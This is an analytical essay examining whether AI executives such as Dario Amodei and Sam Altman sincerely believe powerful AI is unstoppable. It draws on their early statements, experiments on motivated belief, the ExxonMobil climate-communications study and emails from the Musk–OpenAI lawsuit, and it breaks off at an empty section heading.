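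Amodei took powerful AI seriously when he had no company to promote, but he wasn't yet calling it unstoppable. He also thought it would be relatively easy to rally people behind safety. By January 2026 he was writing that it would be very difficult for civilisation to restrain AI at all.

| Founder | Early evidence | What it expressed | His company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011, or more than two decades ago by his own account | A dated forecast | DeepMind, 2010; Google bought it in 2014 |
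| Hassabis | 2010 | A commitment to build AGI | DeepMind, 2010 |
| Amodei | October 2013 | A forecast about machine vision, and doubts about the danger | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Musk | 2014 | A warning | OpenAI, 2015; xAI, 2023 |
| Altman | February 2015 | A warning | OpenAI, December 2015 |

These dates are good evidence that the founders expected powerful AI, and in some cases feared it, before it made them rich. They are much weaker evidence that the founders believed AI was "unstoppable", since they didn't claim that in any of these public statements.

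This defence doesn't cover the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, who may believe everything they say about AI today but didn't say it before they profited from it. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", though Microsoft had by then put billions into OpenAI. That November Huang told the New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

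### Why Amodei thinks nobody can stop it

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains in four steps why he considers even a substantial slowdown untenable.

1. The recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power.
2. Many can follow it. If one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian countries will keep going.
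3. The rewards are vast, amounting to trillions of dollars a year as well as military power.
4. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop.

His confidence in the recipe comes from scaling laws, the observation that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and model size. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, traces this confidence to Amodei's work at the Chinese company Baidu, which he joined in November 2014. His team there found that bigger speech-recognition models worked better, and he told Kantrowitz that the "very smooth trends" had a big impact on him. But following the recipe can be expensive. GPT-3, the language model whose development he later led at OpenAI, took more than half of the company's computing power and cost tens of millions of dollars. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief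 AI scientist, have suggested that the recipe is incomplete and that human-level AI will need further breakthroughs.

The second premise fits Amodei's experience. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Kantrowitz writes that Google mostly left it unused while OpenAI started building with it. Amodei and a handful of colleagues then left OpenAI, and their new company of 15 to 20 people grew into one of OpenAI's main rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared at a fortieth of its competitors' prices. Anyone who had watched this from inside the industry might well conclude that if one developer holds back, another will always go ahead.

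Some AI executives started their companies because they believed somebody would build AI anyway, and they did a good deal to bring it about. Musk funded OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control AI, and Amodei left OpenAI because he didn't trust its leaders.

Amodei also qualifies the second premise. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks would hold those countries back for a few years and let the democracies build more carefully. If that would work, governments can withhold something AI developers need. He calls the result only a "slight moderation", and even that may be optimistic, since a capable state that can't train a leading model might steal one.

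The third premise overlooks that racing is only worthwhile if the winner is likely to survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government assigns a value of 100 to building powerful AI while its rival holds back, and 50 to a slowdown that both sides keep to. If racing is safe, the government will break the deal. But if racing carries a 30% chance of a catastrophe valued at −200, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10, and the government does better to keep the deal as long as its rival does. With these numbers, keeping the deal is the better choice once the risk exceeds about 17%. The more seriously other governments take Amodei's warnings, the less reason they have to "simply keep going".

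The fourth premise is the weakest. Nobody has an enforcement mechanism today, but governments might be able to build one. Some AI safety researchers who agree with much of the essay think the United States and China could verify and enforce a mutual slowdown. They concede that the most useful deals would be considerably harder to police than the easiest arms control treaties, but others would be simple, such as one in which each side destroys a large fraction of its AI chips. They doubt that politicians will want a deal.

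A rough calculation shows how long such a deal might delay powerful AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of that computing power by roughly another three. Suppose that at those rates powerful AI is five years away. If a treaty froze computing power while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same progress would take about twelve years. The delay would be shorter if AI systems sped up the research on algorithms, and longer if researchers made less progress with fewer chips for their experiments. Cheating would also get easier with time, because a country could spread its training across many small sites. But even a treaty that held for only five or ten years would count as slowing AI substantially.

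Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that in a September essay he proposed an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. He compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and described it as just at the edge of what is possible. He also gave a different reason for having opposed a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, he wrote, so the extra time would have been wasted.

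In November he still called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disagrees on both points in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

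"Undesirable" matters more here than "infeasible". Amodei thinks that AI will do enormous good and that his company can build it safely, so he would oppose a halt even if governments could enforce one. That is a respectable position, but it gives him little reason to look hard for ways to make a halt work. His career would have taught almost anybody the first three premises. In January he was more certain of the fourth than his evidence justified, but he could still have been sincere, since people are often too sure of things they honestly believe.

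### Building what would come anyway

An executive can believe that AI will arrive whatever anyone does and still spend billions of dollars building it, because they can care who builds it first and how. Amodei calls the technology inevitable but thinks both of those questions are still open.

In November Amodei argued that when a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how carefully they train it, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. A careful company could therefore leave the world safer than if the company had never existed.

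Anthropic could also lead its rivals to adopt responsible practices. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and the evidence for it is mostly his own account.

The defence assumes that the company's entry doesn't speed things up much, that its care makes a real difference, and that it stays careful when competitors are close behind. But the speed-up can add more risk than the care removes. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose that the chance of disaster would be 20% without the company, and that its good example lowers this to 18%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and the lost time adds three points, the chance rises to 21%. Its founders would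 have made the world more dangerous while correctly believing that AI was coming anyway. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

To justify founding Anthropic, Amodei needs to believe only that others would have built powerful AI nearly as fast without him. He makes a stronger claim, that all the world's governments together couldn't stop it from being built. Because that claim is useful against anyone who proposes a law to stop every company at once, including his, it deserves more suspicion than his decision to start the company.

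"Someone else would do it" can also excuse the work however dangerous it becomes. Amodei does set a limit, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". In March 2023 the company went further, saying that if safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, it would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could work to prevent dangerous AI. That plan makes sense only if those institutions could succeed. Perhaps Amodei thinks clear proof of danger would change the politics, in which case he sees AI as inevitable only until people are frightened enough to stop it.

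### What journalists and colleagues report

Kantrowitz conducted more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors for a profile that first appeared in his newsletter, Big Technology. The profile describes a reason, unrelated to money, for Amodei to want powerful AI. His father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a new treatment let doctors cure 95% of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients. Amodei had moved from physics to biology, but he decided that biology was too complex for human researchers alone and that AI was the only technology that could "bridge that gap".

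This makes it more likely that he means what he says, but it doesn't make him impartial. Grief can motivate a belief just as money can, and a man who badly wants faster cures has a reason to believe that the technology that could bring them is coming.

Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei, told Kantrowitz that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work". Clark said the strangest thing about Anthropic's early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". At the time they were meeting for lunch in a San Francisco park and bringing their own chairs. Eric Schmidt, one of the first investors, says he had essentially no data to go on and expected "a very interesting research lab". Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that, according to Amodei, the founders had no idea how they would make money. But they told investors they could build leading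 models at a tenth of the usual cost.

In 2025, after the bet had paid off, Clark and Amodei described what they had felt around 2021. People tend to remember a winning bet as obvious, and both men own part of the company. Amodei's earlier actions are better evidence. A research director who puts more than half of his employer's computing power into one very large model probably expects scale to work, though he wasn't spending his own money.

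Even some of Amodei's harshest critics describe him as a believer. Huang told reporters that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", which Amodei called an outrageous lie. On other occasions Huang has suspected ulterior motives. In October 2026 Fortune reported that LeCun had called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei is wrong but not lying.

Amodei has also privately turned down an easier message. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that at a meeting in 2026, a director suggested a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying that this was what people had done in the past. If he were only after popularity, he would probably have agreed. But he may have thought that candour would serve Anthropic better, and the suggestion did not concern whether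 anyone can stop AI.

Around the end of 2023, a journalist asked an employee of another leading AI company whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee said they had discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This evidence comes from one anonymous person who works in the industry, and it concerns the founders' fear of extinction rather than whether they believe AI is inevitable.

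Several people have reported that Google co-founder Larry Page privately called efforts to prevent human extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense" and described superintelligent machines as "just the next step in evolution". If those reports are accurate, he almost certainly meant what he said, because such remarks would have been bad publicity.

### Would they still believe it without the money?

Early statements show that money didn't create these beliefs, but it may still have sustained them. A doctor who believed in a treatment before he opened a clinic to sell it may be slower than other doctors to notice that it doesn't work.

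Altman's warnings faded as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think that "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. He may have learned something reassuring from the models, or he may have found the fear inconvenient once he had customers and regulators to deal with. Some observers suspect that he voiced the fear to raise money for OpenAI. He continued to expect powerful AI, but that expectation never became inconvenient, so it has not been tested in the same way.

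Defenders can argue more strongly from successful predictions than from dates. People who believed AI would keep improving made predictions, and many came true. Amodei expected larger models to work better, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 did. Executives could keep believing something with that record even without a financial motive.

Some people without shares in AI companies also expect powerful AI. Lifland, who does not run an AI company, takes its approach so seriously that he measures proposed delays in weeks and months. In 2013, Yudkowsky was already worrying about an AGI project "30 years from now that's about to destroy the world". If people without a financial stake expect AGI too, it is hard to argue that executives could expect it only because they are paid to.

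The same comparison provides less evidence that executives sincerely believe AI is unstoppable. Lifland agrees with Amodei that powerful AI is close and dangerous, but thinks governments should try to stop the race. If money helps sustain any of the executives' beliefs, it is most likely this one. But the two groups may have disagreed before anyone paid them, because people who think AI can be stopped have good reason to campaign for stopping it, while those who think it is unstoppable have more reason to join an AI company.

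## The case that belief and interest work together

Executives would say much the same things about AI whether they believe it is unstoppable, are trying to sell it, or both. Some writers therefore argue that their claims can be both sincere and strategic. Prospect says the technology companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves".

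People who reject the choice between belief and interest can mean four different things. Money may change what executives believe. Investors may pick executives who already believed. Executives may not care whether their claims are true. Their opinions may hardly matter, because a claim can help make itself true if enough people accept it. An executive can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

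### How interest bends belief

The best evidence that interest changes belief comes from experiments that assign people a side at random. People tend to choose sides they already agree with. If a coin toss assigns the sides instead and the two groups then disagree, the assignment must have caused the disagreement.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired up 98 business students as opponents in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of case material and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then tried to settle. On average, the students playing the motorcyclist guessed $21,783 more than those playing the driver, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. When the researchers told other pairs to list the weaknesses in their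 own case before guessing, the gap shrank to $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle instead of 35%.

Telling people about the bias did not help. In earlier work by the same researchers, people who had heard about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they themselves were immune. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence and also report it among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

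It may matter when people learn which side they are on. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version of the lawsuit experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the file and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The idea was that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. Students who knew their role first settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They counted the replication as a success, although their statistical analysis favoured no effect.

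If timing does matter, it also matters when AI executives came to their views. Legg expected human-level AI long before it could make him rich, so he resembles a student who read the file first. Amodei was not calling AI unstoppable in 2013, and he was already running Anthropic when he wrote an essay calling it that.

Executives also have to persuade people, and *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested whether expecting to do so is enough alone to make people more confident. In the first experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test, and half were told that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top two of their group of four, and was paid for accuracy. Half the participants were in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50%. It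 was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade employers and 57.8% among the others. The difference was barely statistically significant and depended on one unusual participant, but a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

Before the interviews, the researchers gave the candidates feedback that was sometimes wrong by chance, so some became more confident for no good reason. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate of a candidate by about a third of a point. The effect did not appear among employers who had taken a short tutorial in spotting lies.

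Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same thing outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions that assign sides at random. The 473 debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare, and just before speaking they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. Debaters arguing for a motion gave answers 7.2 percentage points more favourable to it than their opponents did. They also thought it 5.9 points more likely that their side would win the parallel debates in other rooms, where their own skill had no effect. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not close either gap, and most of the gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. But when debaters divided money between charities, one of which was linked to the motion,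 the side they were arguing had little effect on their choice before the debate and only a small one after it.

Legal training doesn't seem to protect people either. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue or judge a mock Supreme Court case. Over half of those representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. Most had learned their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

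### From students to chief executives

The experiments don't show that chief executives are far more biased than the participants, even though executives have far more at stake than a course grade or €15. The 7.2-point gap is between two opposed sides, and the researchers found that each had moved about equally far from the competition's neutral judges, or about 3.6 points. If an executive's view shifted by that much, someone who would otherwise have put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40% would put it at about 44%, which isn't enough to turn a doubter into a believer. The effects at the competitions were only about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory studies.

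No experiment, however, has reproduced an executive's situation of making the same case for years among colleagues who are making it too. More time may not make the bias worse. In one of Spamann's classes, students learned their roles five days ahead and were less divided than students who learned theirs on the day, though he did not assign the timing at random.

The more experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as the less experienced ones, but just as much about which side would win. An AI executive may similarly be fairly reliable on whether the next model will beat the last one, since he soon finds out, but much less reliable on whether governments could stop AI, where he gets no such feedback.

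Schwardmann and colleagues cite research in which managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. They also review a laboratory study in which people who stood to earn a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. So an executive who puts his own money into AI may be sincere, but his financial interest may still have shaped his belief.

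Spamann prefers to call the bias "role-induced" because it lasts after people have left the role and have nothing left to gain. Perhaps the bias arises because people who spend time looking for arguments on one side remember those arguments most easily. If so, an executive who sold all his shares would still be biased. So would a campaigner who has spent ten years arguing that AI can be stopped, or a podcast host who has spent ten years arguing that AI is hype.

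### Believers chosen for the job

Practising lawyers also tend to be too optimistic about their own cases, but Spamann points out that they have some choice about which side to work for. They may have held their opinions before they took the case. AI executives also chose their side, and a founder who doubted that AGI was possible would probably have started a different kind of company.

Investors then choose among the founders. The "employers" in the intelligence-test experiment favoured confident candidates, including those who were confident by accident. At the debating competitions, people whose own beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. These results suggest that a venture capitalist who backs the most convincing founder will tend to choose believers, even without looking for them. A board choosing a new chief executive may do the same.

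If that is how people reach the top, they all mean what they say and none of them had to change their opinion, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informed person has a 60% chance of concluding that AI is unstoppable if it really is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Each person who reaches that conclusion then raises the odds that it is true by a factor of 1.5. If seven people picked at random all reach it independently, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 to the seventh power, or about 17.

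Now suppose that seven boards each interview a hundred such people and hire one who thinks AI is unstoppable. Each board will find about sixty believers if the claim is true and about forty if it is false. It can hire one in either case, so the seven chief executives will agree whether or not they are right. Their agreement is therefore no evidence for the claim, even though each of them is sincere and may have reached his opinion carefully. We could learn much more from the opinions of the 693 people who weren't hired.

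Real boards don't select that strictly. Nadella and Huang were running Microsoft and Nvidia long before ChatGPT, so nobody hired them for their views on AGI, and both have sounded less enthusiastic about AGI than the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Selection would explain that difference, but so would interest, because Microsoft and Nvidia can make plenty of money from AI that falls well short of AGI.

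Selection also can't explain why someone changes his message while he keeps his job, as Altman did when his warnings of extinction faded.

### Not caring whether it is true

In his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say without caring whether it is true, and distinguished it from lying. A liar has to keep in mind what he thinks is true in order to lead his listener away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and if it turns out to be true, that is luck. He misleads people mainly about himself, by letting them assume that he is trying to get things right.

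An executive could easily call AGI inevitable because investors like the claim and he has heard other people make it, without ever having asked himself whether it is true.

An executive's private papers would be the best evidence of whether he is lying, sincere or bullshitting. A liar's papers would contain an estimate that contradicts what he says in public, while a sincere man's would roughly match it. A bullshitter's might contain no estimate, or several inconsistent ones, because he never needed one. His reaction to a failed forecast would also help. Someone who cares about the truth wants to know why he was wrong, whereas a bullshitter gives a new date without asking why. An interviewer could also ask him what would prove him wrong, which he may never have thought about.

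Legg does well by these tests because he published a dated forecast and later said whether he had changed his mind. Amodei sets out his premises and attaches rough probabilities to his dates, so critics can challenge them. Altman and Musk do worse when they say the singularity has arrived without defining it. Prospect similarly complains that people who promote AGI usually describe a machine that can match the average person at any cognitive task, but when asked about empathy or emotional intelligence, they reply that of course they didn't mean those.

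This kind of vagueness is only weak evidence of indifference, since many people sincerely believe in progress but couldn't define it. An executive can also care whether one claim is true and be careless about another. The head of an AI company has to decide how many chips to order, so he needs a real opinion about how fast the technology is improving. But he can run the company without working out whether all the world's governments together could stop it. Indifference is therefore more plausible for the "unstoppable" claim than for the arrival claim.

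### Claims that help to make themselves true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example was a financially sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The bank fails whether or not the person who started the rumour believed it.

Harro van Lente and other researchers in the sociology of expectations have studied how promises about new technology work in a similar way. A promise attracts money and talent, and the people who accept this support are then under pressure to deliver what was promised. A standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would double at a regular pace. Chipmakers and their suppliers later planned around it, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up.

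AI could work like this too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if investors spend $5 trillion on it, and a 10% chance if they spend $500 billion. They will spend the larger sum only if they think the chance is at least 50%. If they start out believing it is 60%, they will spend $5 trillion and be right, and if they start out believing it is 10%, they will spend $500 billion and also be right. An executive who persuades them to raise their estimate from 10% to 60% makes AGI by 2035 six times as likely, whether or not he believes what he tells them.

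This works only if the obstacle is a lack of money and talent. The Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s had plenty of money and still failed. If human-level AI requires a new scientific idea, confidence will help only to the extent that it attracts funding for more people to look for one.

The "unstoppable" claim depends much less on engineering, because it is about what people will choose. If every government believes that its rivals would never keep to a slowdown, none will pay for the inspectors and chip monitoring needed to enforce an agreement. The lack of a meaningful way to enforce one is among the reasons Amodei gave in January 2026 for calling a substantial slowdown untenable. But if a claim is true only because people believe it, it can stop being true if enough of them change their minds.

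In June 2026, after Amodei published a plan for regulating AI, The New Republic gave a different reason for setting sincerity aside. It allowed that he may believe his frightening stories. But it said that, "genuine or not", talk of AI's almost mystical powers lets Amodei and Altman present themselves as the only people who understand AI and who should therefore decide how to regulate it. Because this argument is about who writes the rules, it would hold even if AGI never came.

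The article compares the two men's proposals with the climate plans of oil companies. Before the United Nations climate talks in Glasgow in 2021, a few European producers published fairly plausible plans to cut back oil and gas, apparently in part because they feared that governments might force them to. The article says such moves "weren't all cynical theatrics". Governments never forced them to make the cuts, and companies have since abandoned most of the industry's plans. Whether anyone would make the companies follow through mattered more than whether their managers were sincere.

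That is a good reason to watch what companies are forced to do, but it doesn't make their leaders' beliefs irrelevant. The New Republic doesn't really treat them as irrelevant either, since it concludes that Amodei and Altman are above all "wealthy men who want to keep getting wealthier", which is a claim about their motives. We also can't determine from their motives whether AI is dangerous. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone.

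### When it matters what he believes

An executive's speech can move markets whether or not he means it. But a student deciding whether to spend ten years training as a radiologist wants to know whether the executive's forecast reflects what he has seen in unreleased models. It does to some extent if he has a motivated belief, but not if he is bullshitting. The student should still discount a forecast based on motivated belief, although the experiments are a poor guide to how much. Sincerity also matters in court, since the law treats an honest mistake differently from an opinion the speaker never held.

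Whether an executive believes his own claims matters most when his beliefs and his profits conflict. For most AI executives they usually don't, so anyone can predict much of what they will do from their incentives alone. But Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that promise is worth something only if he means it.

Even if he does mean it, keeping the promise depends on how he judges the evidence, and he would be judging it while running a company that, in June 2026, was approaching a valuation of $1 trillion. A man with a motivated belief could keep his word and never conclude that the time had come to stop. Warning him about this bias would probably do little good, because the people Babcock and colleagues warned saw it only in their opponents. Making people write down the weaknesses in their own case did work. A promise to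 stop is therefore worth more if the company has written down beforehand which findings would make it stop, and more still if someone with no stake in the company decides whether it has found them.

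## Do executives say the same thing to every audience?

An executive who tells one audience the opposite of what he tells another has misled at least one of them. Outsiders seldom get to read what executives write to each other, so they can rarely compare it with what executives say in public. Two Harvard researchers were able to make that comparison for an oil company.

### The ExxonMobil study

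Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, sorted 187 of the company's documents on climate change by how easily the public could read them. Internal papers were the least accessible, followed by peer-reviewed research and less formal publications such as speeches and pamphlets. The most accessible were "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times that looked like opinion pieces. For each document, Supran and Oreskes recorded whether the company acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused, cast doubt on it, did both or took no position. One of them coded all the documents, and as a check both independently coded the same 36, agreeing on the overall position 89% of the time.

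They also had to decide which doubts were reasonable, since an honest scientist in 1982 could doubt that warming had begun. They excused doubts about whether warming was real in documents dated through 1990, and doubts about whether people were causing it in those dated through 1995. The UN's climate panel reached the two conclusions in those years.

| Type of document | Number | Number that took a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
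|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

ExxonMobil expressed doubt in 81% of the advertorials that took a position. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public. In 24 of the other documents, staff discussed the risk that the company would end up with oil and gas it couldn't sell, but no advertorial mentioned this risk.

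The contrast between internal papers and advertorials is less clear than the percentages suggest. All but two of the internal papers date from before the climate panel's 1990 report, whereas the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The 80% figure also depends on excusing early doubts. Without that allowance, only 17% of the internal papers simply acknowledged human-caused warming, and 61% were mixed. Better evidence comes from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the company's scientific papers contradicted its advertorials from the same years. However, Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and Mobil ran the 1997 advertorials. V. Swarup of ExxonMobil criticised the study in print, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*.

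Supran and Oreskes also looked for the argument that climate change might be too hard or too costly to stop, the closest thing in their study to an inevitability claim. Only two of the 72 peer-reviewed papers made this argument. To repeat the study on AI, a researcher would need to compare dated private estimates of when AGI will arrive and whether governments could prevent it with public statements from the same years.

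No equally complete archive exists for AI companies. Most of the private messages the public can read come from lawsuits, and lawyers choose exhibits that help their side. The exhibits cover OpenAI best and Microsoft a little, and they show Google DeepMind mainly as its rivals saw it.

### What Altman told Musk in 2015

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been considering whether it was possible to "stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded "almost definitely not". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the filings in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If AI was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and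 the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman made the "unstoppable" claim in private, before OpenAI existed. He made a version of the "someone worse" claim in the next sentence, but he named Google as the rival, whereas executives today usually name China.

But a private message can still be a pitch. Altman wanted support from Musk, who was rich and already warning people about AI. Someone frightened of AI won't pay to build it unless he thinks it is coming anyway, so Altman's proposal depended on the claim that AI was inevitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Altman had a 60% chance of writing this if he believed it and a 30% chance if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if we start with a 50% probability that he was sincere, the message raises it to 67%. A note to someone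 he had no need to persuade would have been much stronger evidence.

The email is therefore moderately good evidence that Altman thought nobody could stop AI. It doesn't show how carefully he had considered the question, because he gave no reasons.

Altman also promised in the email that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. A month later, he and Musk discussed a public letter calling for AI regulation. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that Altman wanted to delay the letter until the lab was under way. He could then release it with a message saying that, now that they were starting the lab, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off, and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

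This is strategic messaging, since Altman was drafting the story he would later tell about how he came to his view. But he had already used his public blog that March to call on governments to regulate superhuman AI. He told Musk and the public the same thing about whether regulation was a good idea, while managing when people would hear it and how it would make the lab look.

### What the founders told each other

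People often reveal more about their beliefs when they are arguing about something else. Someone who assumes AGI is coming during a dispute about management usually isn't trying to persuade the reader of it, as he might be if he stated it directly.

In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were fighting over who would control a planned for-profit company. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk, their main funder, that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Sutskever and Brockman wrote "if the project succeeds", so they weren't treating success as certain. But they would hardly have risked their relationship with Musk over who would control a machine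 that didn't exist if they thought it was only a fundraising story.

The same email is less reassuring about Altman. After working with him for nearly two years, Sutskever and Brockman told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they still had to ask, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. People seldom notice such a motive in themselves, and they are even less likely to admit it to the people they are negotiating with.

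Some reports of these exhibits confuse who wrote what. Tom's Hardware attributes to Musk the remark that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but Sutskever and Brockman wrote those words in an email to Musk, telling him that this was his concern and that they shared it. Musk did worry about Hassabis. According to messages listed by Internal Tech Emails, he said in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and wrote in December 2018 that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands. These private fears match his public warnings at the time.

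The clearest gap between these emails and the founders' public statements is about openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders announced that they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup". The founders hadn't lied about what OpenAI was doing that winter, but a researcher who joined because of its openness would have wanted to know that they expected OpenAI to become less open.

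Brockman also kept a diary, which became evidence in the lawsuit. In a 2017 entry, he asked himself what would get him to a fortune of $1 billion. He also wrote that he couldn't say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because that would have been a lie if they set up a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI says that Musk has taken the entries out of context. People writing in a diary usually have nobody to persuade, so the entries are good evidence that money was on Brockman's mind. They are not evidence that he doubted AGI, because expecting OpenAI to build it would have given him more reason to think about his share.

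Each side in the lawsuit has published the emails that support its case. OpenAI released one from November 20, 2015, in which Musk said it would probably be better to have a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit". *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a summary on the site TechYes, describes another from the same month in which he suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a nonprofit. Reading only one of these emails would give the wrong idea of what he wanted. Fortune (2024) reported a later message in which Musk called Tesla the only path that could hope to compete with Google, but said the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

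The case, which went to trial in 2026, was about what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk and whether they had kept those promises. A verdict for either side therefore couldn't settle whether any of them thought AI was unstoppable.

A different lawsuit, the US government's antitrust case against Google, made public an email from Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, sent it to Nadella and Bill Gates on June 12, 2019, under the heading "Thoughts on OpenAI". In the parts the court released, Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of the big AI labs' work, but had become very worried after looking into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to do a deal with OpenAI. A month later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies announced that they would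 work together towards AGI.

Microsoft's public announcement of its OpenAI investment was about AGI, but Scott's private argument for the deal was about catching up with Google. A company can make one investment for both reasons. Still, if Scott thought the prospect of AGI would justify the deal, he had every reason to tell his boss that it was coming, and in the released passages he argues from competition instead. This fits Nadella's remark four years later that he wasn't worried about AGI "showing up". Microsoft's leaders could sincerely back OpenAI without expecting what its founders expected.

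### Senators and lobbyists

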